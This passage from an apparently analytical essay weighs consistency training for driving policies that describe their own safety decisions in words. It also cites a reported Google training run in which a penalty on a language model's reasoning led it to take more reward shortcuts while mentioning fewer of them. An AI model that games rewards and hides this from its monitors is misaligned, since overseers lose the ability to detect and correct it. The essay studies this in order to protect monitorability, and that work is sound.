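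Foutter and colleagues also come close, by using the same hazard images to compare policies trained with different rewards. But the published comparison leaves out the supervised policy from which three of those policies started, and it scores predicted paths rather than executed motion. Karnik and colleagues used executed motion but changed the text of a finished policy, so their results don't show what training did to it.

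### The case for consistency training

A policy that often contradicts itself gives a supervisor very little useful information. NVIDIA's supervised model had a match score of 0.62, so a monitor that raised an alarm at each mismatch would go off in more than a third of cases, and people would soon ignore it. In the 1,000-scene example, the untrained policy contradicts itself 30 times by failing to brake for a real hazard and 30 times by sensibly ignoring an imaginary one, so half of the 60 alarms would be false.

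Training can make a safety statement a commitment that a passenger, an engineer or another program can check a few seconds later. If training mainly changes the motion, it also prevents real failures, as with the 30 hazards in the example where the car begins to brake. If the motion comes to depend on the text, a correction in words can change what the machine does. These benefits are useful to someone who has to supervise a robot without reading its network, even if the stated reasons remain doubtful.

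### The case against it

In the 100-scene example, fitting the text to the motion raised agreement to 100% but removed the monitor's only warning of a failure to brake. A developer could mistake the higher agreement for a sign that the policy had become more trustworthy.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues describe reading a language model's reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to detect an intent to misbehave. Because this kind of monitoring may be fragile, they ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. The same advice applies to a driving policy that overlooks a pedestrian. The policy has no bad intent to hide, but a reward on its text can still remove information that a supervisor needs.

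Google has described such a loss in a language model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without doing the task as intended) accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. The measurements come from a small training run that was not part of any production model. They appear in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage.

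Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

If the 26% is roughly the growth in the number of shortcuts, then 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number mentioned in the model's text fell from 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. A supervisor who relied on the text would have thought the problem was shrinking slightly.

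A consistency reward reinforces accurate admissions, whereas Google's penalty discouraged the model from writing about a shortcut regardless of what it then did. Under a rule that compares only the decision with the path, a policy that writes "there is a pedestrian, but I will keep my speed" and then keeps its speed gets the full reward, so hiding its plan would not increase its reward.

Training instead discourages promises that the policy does not keep, such as the "yield" in the GRPO example. The check resembles Google's penalty more closely when it also covers the policy's stated reasons. Under Yang and colleagues' rules, a policy that has not learned to brake loses reward if it lists an immediate obstacle. Without something like their separate reward for accurate scene descriptions, a developer training a driving policy could accidentally repeat what happened at Google.

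This danger is a reason to protect the text during training, by freezing it or rewarding it for accuracy. Leaving the contradictions alone is harder to justify, since a policy that plans to brake and doesn't is dangerous with or without a warning. Developers can also preserve some of the warning by having a separate model, trained without the match reward, describe the same scene. If that model reports a pedestrian and the policy does not, developers can still see the disagreement.

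### An acceptance procedure

To decide whether to rely on a policy's safety statements, an evaluator could first specify the intended use and set aside test scenes that the developer has never used for training. The tests also need a different judge from the one that supplied the reward. If the developer repeatedly picks the version of the policy that scores best on these tests, the tests become part of the training and need to be replaced.

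| Measurement to hold out | Result that would count against trust |
|---|---|
| Hazards reported before and after consistency training, on the same scenes, against labels from people or other sensors | The policy reports fewer real hazards after training, or invents more |
| Every "the path is clear" statement, against the same labels | Any pattern of missed pedestrians, cyclists or obstacles |
| Executed speed and position after each commitment, with a deadline such as "slower within one second" | The forecast is no better than a guess without the text, or clearly worse than for the predicted path |
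| Edits to the decision, the reason and the image, with a paraphrase for comparison | The motion responds to a paraphrase as much as to a new decision, or brakes just as hard for an absurd reason |
| Corrected text inserted where the policy's own text was wrong | The motion changes in the wrong direction, or no more than it does for gibberish |

The first three rows apply to anyone who wants forecasts and hazard reports. The fourth matters only if people will treat the text as an explanation, for example when they investigate a crash. The fifth matters only if people will correct the text.

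The number of scenes limits what a good result can show. If a policy makes n independent statements without an error, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect record in 66 scenes, the size of the inserted-hazard test, would rule out only error rates above about 4.5%. Showing that fewer than one in 1,000 "path is clear" statements is false would take about 3,000 correct statements in a row. These would have to come from separate scenes, because ten statements about the same empty street are hardly more informative than one.

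Developers should give the most weight to a fall in reported hazards alongside a rise in agreement between the policy's text and its actions. This pattern suggests that training has fitted the text to the motion. The developer should then either reject the new version, even if its driving scores have improved, or stop using its text as a source of warnings.
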